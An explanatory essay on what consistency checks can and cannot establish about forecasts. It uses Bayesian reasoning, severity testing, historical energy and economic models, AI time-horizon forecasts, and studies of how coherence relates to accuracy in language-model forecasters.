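# What Consistency Checks Can and Cannot Establish About a Forecast

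## What is a consistency check on a forecast?

A consistency check tests whether a forecast contradicts itself, the data, or other assumptions the forecaster accepts. Economists and energy analysts have run such checks for decades, usually with a computer model, and people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same. A failed check points to a mistake in the forecast or in what it was compared with. Passing a check removes one possible objection but does not by itself make the forecast probable, though readers can easily assume it does.

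A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, by a stated time. For example, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A forecast like this rests on a worldview, a connected set of beliefs that leads a person to expect one kind of future rather than another. Here it would include beliefs about how much of research AI can take over and how long present trends will last.

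A model is a simplified description of some part of the world, used to work out consequences. Everyone uses mental models, as Sterman (1985) points out in *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models*, and these are flexible but hard for anyone else to inspect. Writing a model as a program should make its assumptions visible, though Sterman found many programs too complex and badly documented for that. The computer then derives the consequences of the assumptions without mistakes, but this does not make the assumptions true. Some assumptions are measured numbers, while others are free parameters, which the builder may choose because the data do not settle them.

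A model is predictive when its builder fixes the inputs independently of the answer and offers the output as what to expect. Many models serve other purposes, and *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen of them. Bankes warned in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) that people often confuse prediction with exploratory work, in which an analyst runs a model under many assumptions to learn what follows from each. Models can also be used to check a forecast that someone already holds, and there are three kinds of check.

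### Three kinds of check

The simplest check compares a person's probabilities with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A milestone that arrives by 2028 has also arrived by 2030, so the 2030 figure cannot be smaller. Or suppose the forecaster gives the milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving, and unemployment a 40 percent chance of doubling if it does. The chance of both is then 20 percent, so a forecaster who says 35 percent has to change at least one of the three numbers. The rules of probability don't determine which number to change, or whether any of them is sensible. A forecaster can give the milestone a 2 percent chance or a 98 percent chance and in either case have coherent probabilities, meaning probabilities that obey the rules.

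An analyst can check a model against the real world by running it over years whose outcome is known, called a backcast, and seeing how far the output strays from the record. But the analyst has often used those same years to set the model's parameters, in which case some of the agreement comes from how the model was built. Sterman quotes the economist Lester Thurow, who argued that an analyst who tries enough variables and forms of equation will find a "best" equation that confirms what they already believe. One analyst can confirm that interest rates affect the velocity of money (how quickly money changes hands), and another can confirm that they don't.

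One can also compare a worldview, or the model that expresses it, with other things its holder accepts. This takes no new data, and it can catch errors in a model that fits the past well. Sterman's example is a model of the American economy from the forecasting firm Data Resources, which analysts used in 1979 to test ways of ending oil imports. In the model, a 10 percent rise in the price of oil cut demand by only 2 percent, even in the long run. If each further rise has the same proportional effect, halving consumption takes something like a thirtyfold increase in price, and the model put the necessary price at $800 a barrel. Multiplying that price by the remaining consumption would have shown, in 1979, an oil bill larger than the country's entire gross national product. Nobody accepts that a country can spend more than everything it produces on oil, so the assumed response to price had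 to be wrong. Economists later agreed that demand is much more responsive.

The Project Independence Evaluation System, an energy model that the Federal Energy Administration used in the 1970s, contained a similar contradiction. The agency wanted to know how energy strategies would affect growth, inflation and unemployment, but the model's builders had entered growth and inflation as outside inputs that domestic energy prices could not affect. As a result, even a full embargo on imported oil left the economy unharmed in the model. In 1974 the model projected that the United States would import 3.3 million barrels of oil a day in 1985. Sterman, writing in 1985, put the actual figure at about 5.5 million. He attributes the model's optimistic projections only partly to the missing link between energy and the economy, and adds that nearly all energy models of the time, whatever their type, were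 badly wrong.

### Time horizon and superhuman coder

Most of the later examples come from AI forecasting and use two of its terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to express what AI can do in units of human effort. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each task in a large set, mostly by timing people as they work. They then run the AI system on the same tasks, fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent time horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve crosses 80 percent.

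Despite its name, a two-hour time horizon measures how difficult a task the system can manage, and does not directly measure how long the system works on its own. It also doesn't sharply separate the tasks a system can do from those it can't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean the system can do an experienced employee's working day.

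*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined a milestone called the superhuman coder for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI's near future. To reach it, a company must be able to use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Choosing which experiments to run does not count as coding. One of the paper's methods for estimating the date of this milestone was to estimate when the time horizon would be long enough for such a system.

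### One equation, two uses

An invented example with round numbers has the same shape. An AI system has a time horizon of 1 hour. Somebody holds that a horizon of 1,000 hours, about half a working year, would be enough for a certain milestone. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, then

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings. From 1 hour to 1,000 hours there are 9.97 of them, or about 10.

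The forward calculation starts from a measured doubling time, say 6 months. Ten doublings then take 60 months, so the milestone is 5 years away. The result is the same whether the person doing the calculation expected 2 years or 20. If the figures of 1 hour, 1,000 hours and 6 months are all sound and the trend holds, there is reason to expect the milestone in about 5 years.

A person who already believes, on other grounds, that the milestone is 2 years away can put 24 months into the same equation as the time to threshold and solve for the doubling time, which is about 2.4 months. The result is a condition for the belief to be true, not a forecast, because the date was an input. The milestone can be 2 years away only if the horizon doubles about every 2.4 months, so the next question is whether anything rules out that doubling time.

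Suppose the milestone is ten doublings away and the evidence allows any doubling time from 2 months to 12. Every date between 20 months and 10 years from now then passes the check, including 5 years, which needs a doubling time of 6 months. The threshold for the milestone is also a free parameter, so someone can keep a belief in 2 years without changing the measured doubling time of 6 months. Two years leaves room for four doublings, which take the horizon from 1 hour to 16, and the belief is consistent with the trend if they can persuade themselves that 16 hours is enough for the milestone.

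Whether someone is using the equation to predict or to check depends on which numbers they settled first. The direction of the arithmetic doesn't reliably show this. An analyst who tries several doubling times, picks 6 months because it gives a date that feels right, and then presents the calculation forwards, from doubling time to date, has carried out a check, even though every line looks like a prediction.

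Real forecasts often combine a forward run with judgement. In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) extends the long-run trend, a little under two doublings a year, and gets somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours. Most of the 24 hours came from the forward run and the last few from judgement, and since Cotra gives both numbers, a reader can weigh them separately. By early March a new model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (with a very wide margin of error, from 5.3 to 66), and Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative.

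That is harder when the judgement is mixed in without a label. Otto Eckstein of Data Resources admitted, according to Sterman, that the firm's forecasts were "60% model and 40% judgment". The General Accounting Office ran the models of three leading firms without the forecasters' adjustments. With a fixed money supply, the Data Resources model gave an interest rate of 34 percent after ten years, which the forecasters had lowered to 7 percent. The model had failed a check, since 34 percent clashed with both economic theory and experience, and the forecasters were surely right to overrule it. But the support for 7 percent then came almost entirely from their sense of what interest rates are like.

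Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast also mixes measurement with judgement. They took the starting time horizon from METR's measurements but used their own judgement to estimate the horizon necessary for a superhuman coder. Their estimates differed widely, with one giving a median of 10 years of human work and the other 1.5 months.

### What "not ruled out" means

A forecast that passes a check is usually described as "not ruled out". This always means not ruled out by the data and assumptions used in that check, and a change in either can reverse the result.

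In the invented example, the belief in 2 years requires a doubling time of 2.4 months. Lifland and Jurkovic collected several doubling times from METR's 2025 report: about 7 months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months from 2024 onward (on few data points), and 2.5 months from late 2023 on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of software repairs. Someone who trusts only the longest record will reject the belief because it needs progress nearly three times as fast as any sustained trend, while someone who accepts the software-repair figure will find 2.4 months only slightly too fast.

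The assumption that every doubling takes equally long matters just as much. In one variant of their model, Lifland and Jurkovic let each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then fit into 2 years if the first takes about 3.7 months, and since that is slower than the 3.5-month pace from 2024 onward, the belief passes. The measurements are only partly enough to choose between the two assumptions. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, equal multiples corresponded to roughly equal steps in difficulty, which is somewhat reassuring for an example that starts at 1 hour. But six of the ten doublings lie above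 16 hours, where METR marked its measurements as unreliable with its current tasks in May 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Errors in the human completion times can also shift the forecast's starting point, but the effect on the forecast is modest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent however the analysis treated those errors, while a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, a shift of that size is a little over one doubling, or about seven months on a forecast of 5 years.

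Using a different source of data can change the result far more. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, METR's horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 1,000 hours in the example means real work inside a company, and the 1-hour starting point is too long by a factor of 33, the true starting point is under 2 minutes and the threshold is 15 doublings away. Reaching it in 2 years would then require a doubling time of 1.6 months, faster than any rate Lifland and Jurkovic collected.

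## How much should passing a check raise confidence in a forecast?

Passing a check usually raises confidence in a forecast by less than failing it would lower confidence, partly for a logical reason. If a forecast implies a result that turns out to be false, then the forecast or something else used to derive the result is false. But if the result turns out to be true, the forecast may still be false, because other forecasts can imply the same result. Concluding from the match that the forecast is true is a mistake called "affirming the consequent". *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) illustrates the mistake with a writer who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend who finds the writer at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, because the writer may have decided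 to work in good weather.

In the earlier time-horizon example, the beliefs that the milestone was 2, 5, or 9 years away all passed the check, so passing it gave no reason to prefer any of these dates to the others.

### Where the blame for a failure falls

A failed check is less decisive than the logic suggests, because a forecast can only be checked together with other assumptions. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes two cases from astronomy. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravitation. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain them, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. The mistake was in the assumed list of planets. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit also deviated from the theory. Vulcan did not exist. This time Newton's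 theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

The list of planets was an auxiliary assumption, one that connects a theory with observations without being part of the theory. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to work out how a failed check divides the blame. Let h be the probability of a worldview before the check, and a the probability of the auxiliary assumption if the worldview is true. If the failure shows only that the two cannot both be true, then

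probability of the worldview after a failure = h × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × h)

Confidence in a worldview falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent if the auxiliary assumption was 90 percent probable, but only to 11 percent if the assumption was 50 percent probable. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the worldview and 50 percent sure of the assumption is still 82 percent sure of the worldview afterwards. This person need not be stubborn, but if they thought the two were unrelated, their confidence in the assumption should drop from 50 percent to 9 percent.

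The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), objects that people can choose such probabilities to blame whichever assumption they like. Researchers can often find out which assumption was actually at fault by testing the assumptions separately. Mayo's example is the discovery of prions, the infectious proteins behind kuru and mad cow disease. Biologists held that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes, but Stanley Prusiner's infectious preparations seemed to contain only protein, though the tests might have missed some nucleic acid. Boiling, ultraviolet light and hospital disinfectants, which destroy viruses and bacteria, left the agent active, while substances that destroy proteins stopped it. These results indicated that the biologists' principle was at fault. Forecasters can similarly test an assumption on its own,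 as Fithian did with the assumption that equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty for AI.

### How far a pass moves the odds

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The odds on a worldview are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio for a pass is the chance of passing if the worldview is true divided by the chance of passing if some rival is true instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only through this ratio.

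Suppose a worldview has a prior probability of 20 percent and is certain to pass the check if true, while its rivals pass 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, so passing raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.28 and the probability to about 22 percent. If rivals pass only 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 5, and passing raises the odds to 1.25 and the probability to about 56 percent.

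In whole numbers, out of 1,000 worldviews like this one, 200 are true and all 200 pass. If 90 percent of the 800 false ones also pass, that adds 720, so 200 of the 920 that pass are true. If only 20 percent of the false ones pass, that adds 160, so 200 of the 360 that pass are true.

| How often rivals pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass (20% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20% |
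| 90% | 1.11 | 22% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% |
| 5% | 20 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 96% |

If the auxiliary assumptions are sound, a true worldview is certain to pass, so a failure would reduce the probability to zero. When rivals pass 90 percent of the time, 92 percent of all the worldviews pass, so a pass raises the probability only slightly. Weighted by their likelihoods, the small rise after a pass and the large fall after a failure balance exactly, so nobody can expect to become more confident, on average, by running the check.

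A pass can even count against a worldview. If the worldview had an 80 percent chance of passing and its rivals had a 90 percent chance, the ratio would be below 1, and a pass would lower the worldview's probability from 20 percent to 18 percent.

The figure for rivals is also an average, so it can hide a strong rival that is likely to pass. Suppose the worldview starts at 20 percent and is sure to pass. A single rival starts at 40 percent and is also sure to pass, while the remaining 40 percent belongs to views that are sure to fail. Passing raises the worldview to 33 percent, but it also raises the strong rival to 67 percent, which is still twice as probable.

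Some rival hypotheses may not have occurred to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can almost never calculate how probable the evidence would be if every hypothesis on the list were false, so the 90 percent or 20 percent in the calculation is usually somebody's estimate. A forecaster who wants to use a pass as support has to argue for that estimate as well as report that the worldview passed.

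### Free parameters and what a theory excludes

Free parameters give wrong worldviews more ways to pass. Suppose a wrong worldview has a 20 percent chance of passing with any one setting of a model, and the analyst can try ten settings and keep whichever works. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one setting passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A true worldview was already certain to pass, so its chance doesn't change. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 5 to 1.12. With a prior probability of 20 percent, the probability after a pass falls from 56 percent to 22 percent. In a real model, neighbouring settings tend to give similar results, so it takes more than ten tries to weaken the check this much, but a computer can try thousands.

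Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argued that psychologists made this mistake when they believed theories with free parameters because of their close fit to the data. A good fit doesn't show how much the theory rules out. In the time-horizon example, the belief ruled out only dates earlier than 20 months or later than 10 years, which was very little of what anyone was arguing about.

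A reader also needs to know how firmly the data rule out results the theory cannot fit. The margin of error on the 12-hour horizon that Cotra discussed in March spans more than three and a half doublings, or nearly two years of progress at one doubling every 6 months, so forecasts that differ by a year can easily both agree with the measurement. Finally, Roberts and Pashler ask whether the theory would have fitted the other plausible results. If it would have fitted them all, the actual result couldn't have counted against it.

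This last question is hard to reduce to a formula. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, criticised a proposal to judge how persuasive a model's fit is by the share of all possible data patterns the model can predict. A model might exclude many patterns that nobody expected and still fit every plausible one. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, instead calls a test strong if the theory might plausibly have failed it.

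A theory that rules out more possible outcomes gains more support from passing a test. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl in which one theory predicts three rainy days in Turin next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has 4,060 possible sets of three days, so someone who knew there would be three rainy days but picked the dates at random would have a 1 in 4,060 chance of getting them all right. A correct list of dates would therefore be very impressive.

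Data known in advance can sometimes support a theory. Astronomers knew about Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, and Mayo counts it as strong evidence for Einstein's theory. Einstein had no adjustable number he could set to get the right answer. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), suggest that building a theory around known data is a fault only when nothing in the method guards against overfitting, which means matching the accidents in the data along with the pattern. A forecaster may therefore use the historical record if the method includes some protection against tuning the model until it matches that record.

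### Would the check have exposed an error?

In *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it agrees with the data and there is a high probability that it would not have passed so well if it were false. The committee that investigated the psychologist Diederik Stapel for fraud had a similar rule: facts that might refute a hypothesis should have at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that confirm it.

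How severely data test a claim depends on the claim, so the same data can test one claim well and another badly. In an example of Mayo's that van Dongen and colleagues work through, a damaged cooling system is releasing water into an ecosystem. The water should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. Engineers take 100 measurements with an average of 152, and the standard error of that average is 1 degree. If the true mean were 150 or less, more than 97 percent of such samples would have had a lower average, so the claim that the mean is above 150 has passed a severe test. The corresponding figure is 84 percent for the claim that the mean is above 151, and only 16 percent for the claim that it is above 153. Similarly, a check on an AI forecast might test quite well whether progress has been fast, but hardly test whether a milestone is 2 years away.

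Mayo thinks a high likelihood ratio isn't enough to show that a hypothesis has been well tested. If someone sees one white swan, the hypothesis that 90 percent of swans are white becomes infinitely better supported than the hypothesis that all swans are black. But seeing one swan barely tests the 90 percent figure. Against the hypothesis that 30 percent are white, the ratio is only 3. Mayo also objects that the ratio between two hypotheses is the same whether a researcher stated the better-supported one beforehand or constructed it to fit the data.

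Van Dongen and colleagues had used the swans to make a different point, that a test is stringent only in relation to some alternative. They accept that once the data are in, the Bayesian measure of evidence doesn't depend on how severe the test was. They think severity matters when researchers choose a test, because they can expect stronger evidence from theories with specific, risky predictions. They also complain that Mayo doesn't explicitly require specific predictions.

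For checks on forecasts, much of this disagreement depends on how one describes the evidence. In the example with ten settings, the likelihood ratio was 5 for "the worldview passes with this setting" but 1.12 for "an analyst tried ten settings and found one that passes." A Bayesian who uses the second description will be about as unimpressed as Mayo. Both need to know how many settings the analyst tried, and published models often show only the one that worked.

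### Models of open systems

In 1994, American agencies wanted to "verify" computer models that would help decide, among other things, whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. To verify a model is to show that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues argued that year that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every part is independently known to be correct. Groundwater models are not closed systems, because they require the properties of rock throughout a region, and geologists have measured those properties at only a few places, usually on a smaller scale than the model uses. The measurements also depend on further assumptions.

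Even a model that matches every observation may be wrong. Different models can produce the same output, just as differently shaped curves can fit the same record of AI progress, and two errors in one model can cancel out. Hydrologists tried to guard against this by tuning a model on part of their data and then comparing it with the rest, a step they called verification. The comparison typically went badly, so they adjusted the model again, which turned the test data into more tuning data. Oreskes and colleagues call the resulting agreement "forced empirical adequacy".

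They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, even though some had matched past data well. In some cases the modellers had misunderstood the system, and in others they had not anticipated changes in conditions. Five studies is a small sample, but they directly test whether models that pass a check against past data also predict the future accurately.

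Rykiel (1996) found that some authors thought validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others held that models can only be invalidated. Part of this dispute is about words. Oreskes and colleagues allow that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and they would call a fit good, fair or poor. Their logical argument also applies to every general claim about nature, including ones that nobody seriously doubts, so it cannot by itself show that a particular forecast is weak. The retuning and the failed predictions are better reasons for doubt. Oreskes and colleagues add that a scientist who is asked to use a model to verify a predetermined result should be suspicious.

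### Many checks of different kinds

Passing many checks can provide strong support, even if each check is weak. Oreskes and colleagues accept this, saying that a model is more probably sound when more observations, and more diverse ones, confirm it. The likelihood ratios of independent checks multiply. Suppose a worldview starts at 20 percent and passes five independent checks, each of which rivals pass half the time. The combined ratio is 2⁵, or 32, which raises the probability to 89 percent. If rivals pass each check 90 percent of the time, five passes raise it only to 30 percent, and it takes 16 passes to match the support from passing one check that rivals pass 20 percent of the time.

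The multiplication works only if passing one check does not make a wrong worldview more likely to pass the next. If wrong worldviews have a 50 percent chance of passing the first of five checks, and those that pass it also pass the rest, the last four checks add nothing and the probability stays at 33 percent. Five benchmarks of short, automatically scored software tasks might come close to this, because a worldview that overrates such tasks would pass all five.

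Mayo also argues in *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd stop)* (2018) that passing can be positive evidence, because a claim has evidence for it to the extent that it survives stringent scrutiny. If several scales all show the same weight, one can trust the result without proving that each scale works, since unrelated faults would be unlikely to produce the same error. But if all the scales came from one faulty batch, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. A forecaster with a long list of passes should therefore ask whether a single mistake could explain them all.

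### Outcomes that someone thought impossible

A weak check can matter a lot to someone who had nearly ruled out the outcome. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure of an argument that a milestone cannot arrive within 2 years. If the argument is wrong, they would give the milestone a 20 percent chance, so their overall probability is 5 percent of 20 percent, or 1 percent. If a check then shows that the argument is wrong, their probability rises from 1 percent to 20 percent. Someone who never believed the argument was already at 20 percent, and the check doesn't change their forecast.

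The check does not supply the 20 percent, which has to come from other evidence about how fast AI is progressing. What policy analysts sometimes call an existence proof shows only that something can happen, not how likely it is. The large change also depends on the person having left some room for error. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so someone who means "impossible" literally has to revise the starting probability.

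The prion researchers faced a milder form of this problem. As long as biologists were sure that infection required nucleic acid, they had reason to treat Prusiner's results as a laboratory error, and Prusiner at first suspected a mistake too. Researchers eventually removed the objection by transmitting the disease to animals, which was much stronger evidence than a consistency check because it showed the disease spreading.

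In the time-horizon example, a person might reject the 2-year date because it needs faster doubling than METR has measured. Lifland and Jurkovic's variant, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, answers that objection. The person can no longer call 2 years impossible for that reason, but can still think such steady acceleration is unlikely.

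## Do forecasters whose probabilities agree with one another forecast better?

Most recent studies that compare coherence with accuracy have found that forecasters whose probabilities are more coherent are also more accurate on average, among both people and AI models. But these studies compare forecasters over many questions, so their results give little reason to trust any particular forecast. Making forecasters more coherent also doesn't reliably make them more accurate.

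### Why incoherent probabilities cost something

The traditional argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening, and treats each probability as a fair price. The forecaster should then pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays, so the forecaster spends $1.20 to get $1 back. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that one can therefore test coherence from the forecaster's answers, without knowing what happened.

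A related result, also due to de Finetti, replaces money with accuracy. For any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, note that this holds for any reasonable measure of accuracy. The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Adding the scores for both statements gives:

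| Forecast (event / negation) | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 |

The forecaster who said 60/60 could have improved the score by saying 50/50, without learning anything about the event. On a graph with the two probabilities as coordinates, the coherent pairs form a straight line between the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The forecast 60/60 lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is 50/50. Moving there brings the forecast closer to both outcomes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the score improves by the square of the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

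The improvement is small, and it comes only from moving to a nearby coherent forecast. The 90/10 forecast is also coherent, but if the event fails to happen, it scores about three times as badly as 60/60. Only coherent pairs within about one percentage point of 50/50 beat 60/60 whether or not the event happens. An incoherent forecast can also do much better than a coherent one. If the event happens, 90/15 scores 0.03, while the coherent 50/50 scores 0.50.

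### How researchers tested language models in 2024

We can measure a forecaster's incoherence immediately, but its accuracy only once the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) investigated whether incoherence could be an early sign of inaccuracy. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which newer models have since overtaken.

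The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all due to resolve between May and mid-August 2024. They took another 1,000 from a larger set that a language model had written from news articles about that July and August. Because news articles mostly report things that happened, the researchers had a model change names and other details to produce more questions whose answer was no. All the events came after the models' training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data.

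GPT-4o then turned these questions into logically related sets. Given questions about two events, for example, it could write a third about whether both would happen and a fourth about whether at least one would. A model rated pairs of questions for relevance, to avoid combinations like the value of SpaceX and the rice harvest in Sri Lanka, and a further step removed sets with faulty logic. Most forecasters were given 500 sets for each of ten rules and answered each question separately.

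To put violations of different rules on one scale, Paleka and colleagues imagined a trader who bets against the forecaster. The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices, and the trader may move them. Moving a price from p to q earns log q − log p if the statement turns out true, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it turns out false. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, then

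guaranteed profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

When a and b add up to 1, the expression in the outer brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. For 50 and 60 percent the profit is about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. The 60/60 forecast gives 0.04, while 50 and 51 percent give only 0.0001. The same error gives a larger profit near certainty. Probabilities of 89 and 1 percent miss 100 by ten points, as 50 and 60 do, but the profit is 0.057. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, exceeded it on more than half of the negation sets.

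For each of the ten rules, the table gives the correlation across forecasters between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
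| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable as P | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is no more probable than either, and at least P + Q − 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as probable as either, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
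| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rules about conditional probability predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest rule, gave opposite results on the two sets. Each number is rough because there were so few forecasters. The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent, because including them would have unfairly favoured their hypothesis.

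Some of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since a better model is likely to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for incoherence. A second measure of incoherence, based on statistical sampling, correlated more strongly with the scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

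### What newer models show

Newer models show the same pattern more strongly. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the next day's movement of a stock. Each model saw 60 days of returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events, such as a fall of less than one standard deviation. In one especially incoherent set, a model gave 40 percent to a small fall, 38.33 percent to a small rise, and 81.67 percent to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33 percent. The largest profit a trader could guarantee from all 14 answers together ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. The models' ranking by coherence was close to their ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

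That figure probably overstates the relationship, because both measures came from the same answers. Zhu and colleagues warn that careless answering alone can then produce a correlation, since random errors make a set of probabilities both less coherent and less accurate. The training data for some of the models may also have included the actual stock returns.

*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, uses a broader measure that covers implausible combinations of probabilities as well as illogical ones. Suppose an agent gives an 8 percent chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7 percent chance that it invades Austria. The numbers are coherent, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88 percent chance that it invades Austria. A reviewing model finds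 and corrects such combinations, and FutureSearch measures how far the corrections move the probabilities. It tested nine AI agents on 1,430 questions whose answers were already known, giving them a frozen copy of the web from before the events. The most accurate agent needed the smallest corrections, 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least accurate needed the largest, 2.04. The rank correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.85. However, judging that an invasion of Austria is implausible takes knowledge of the world, so some of this correlation may only show that good forecasters' probabilities agree with the reviewing model's judgments.

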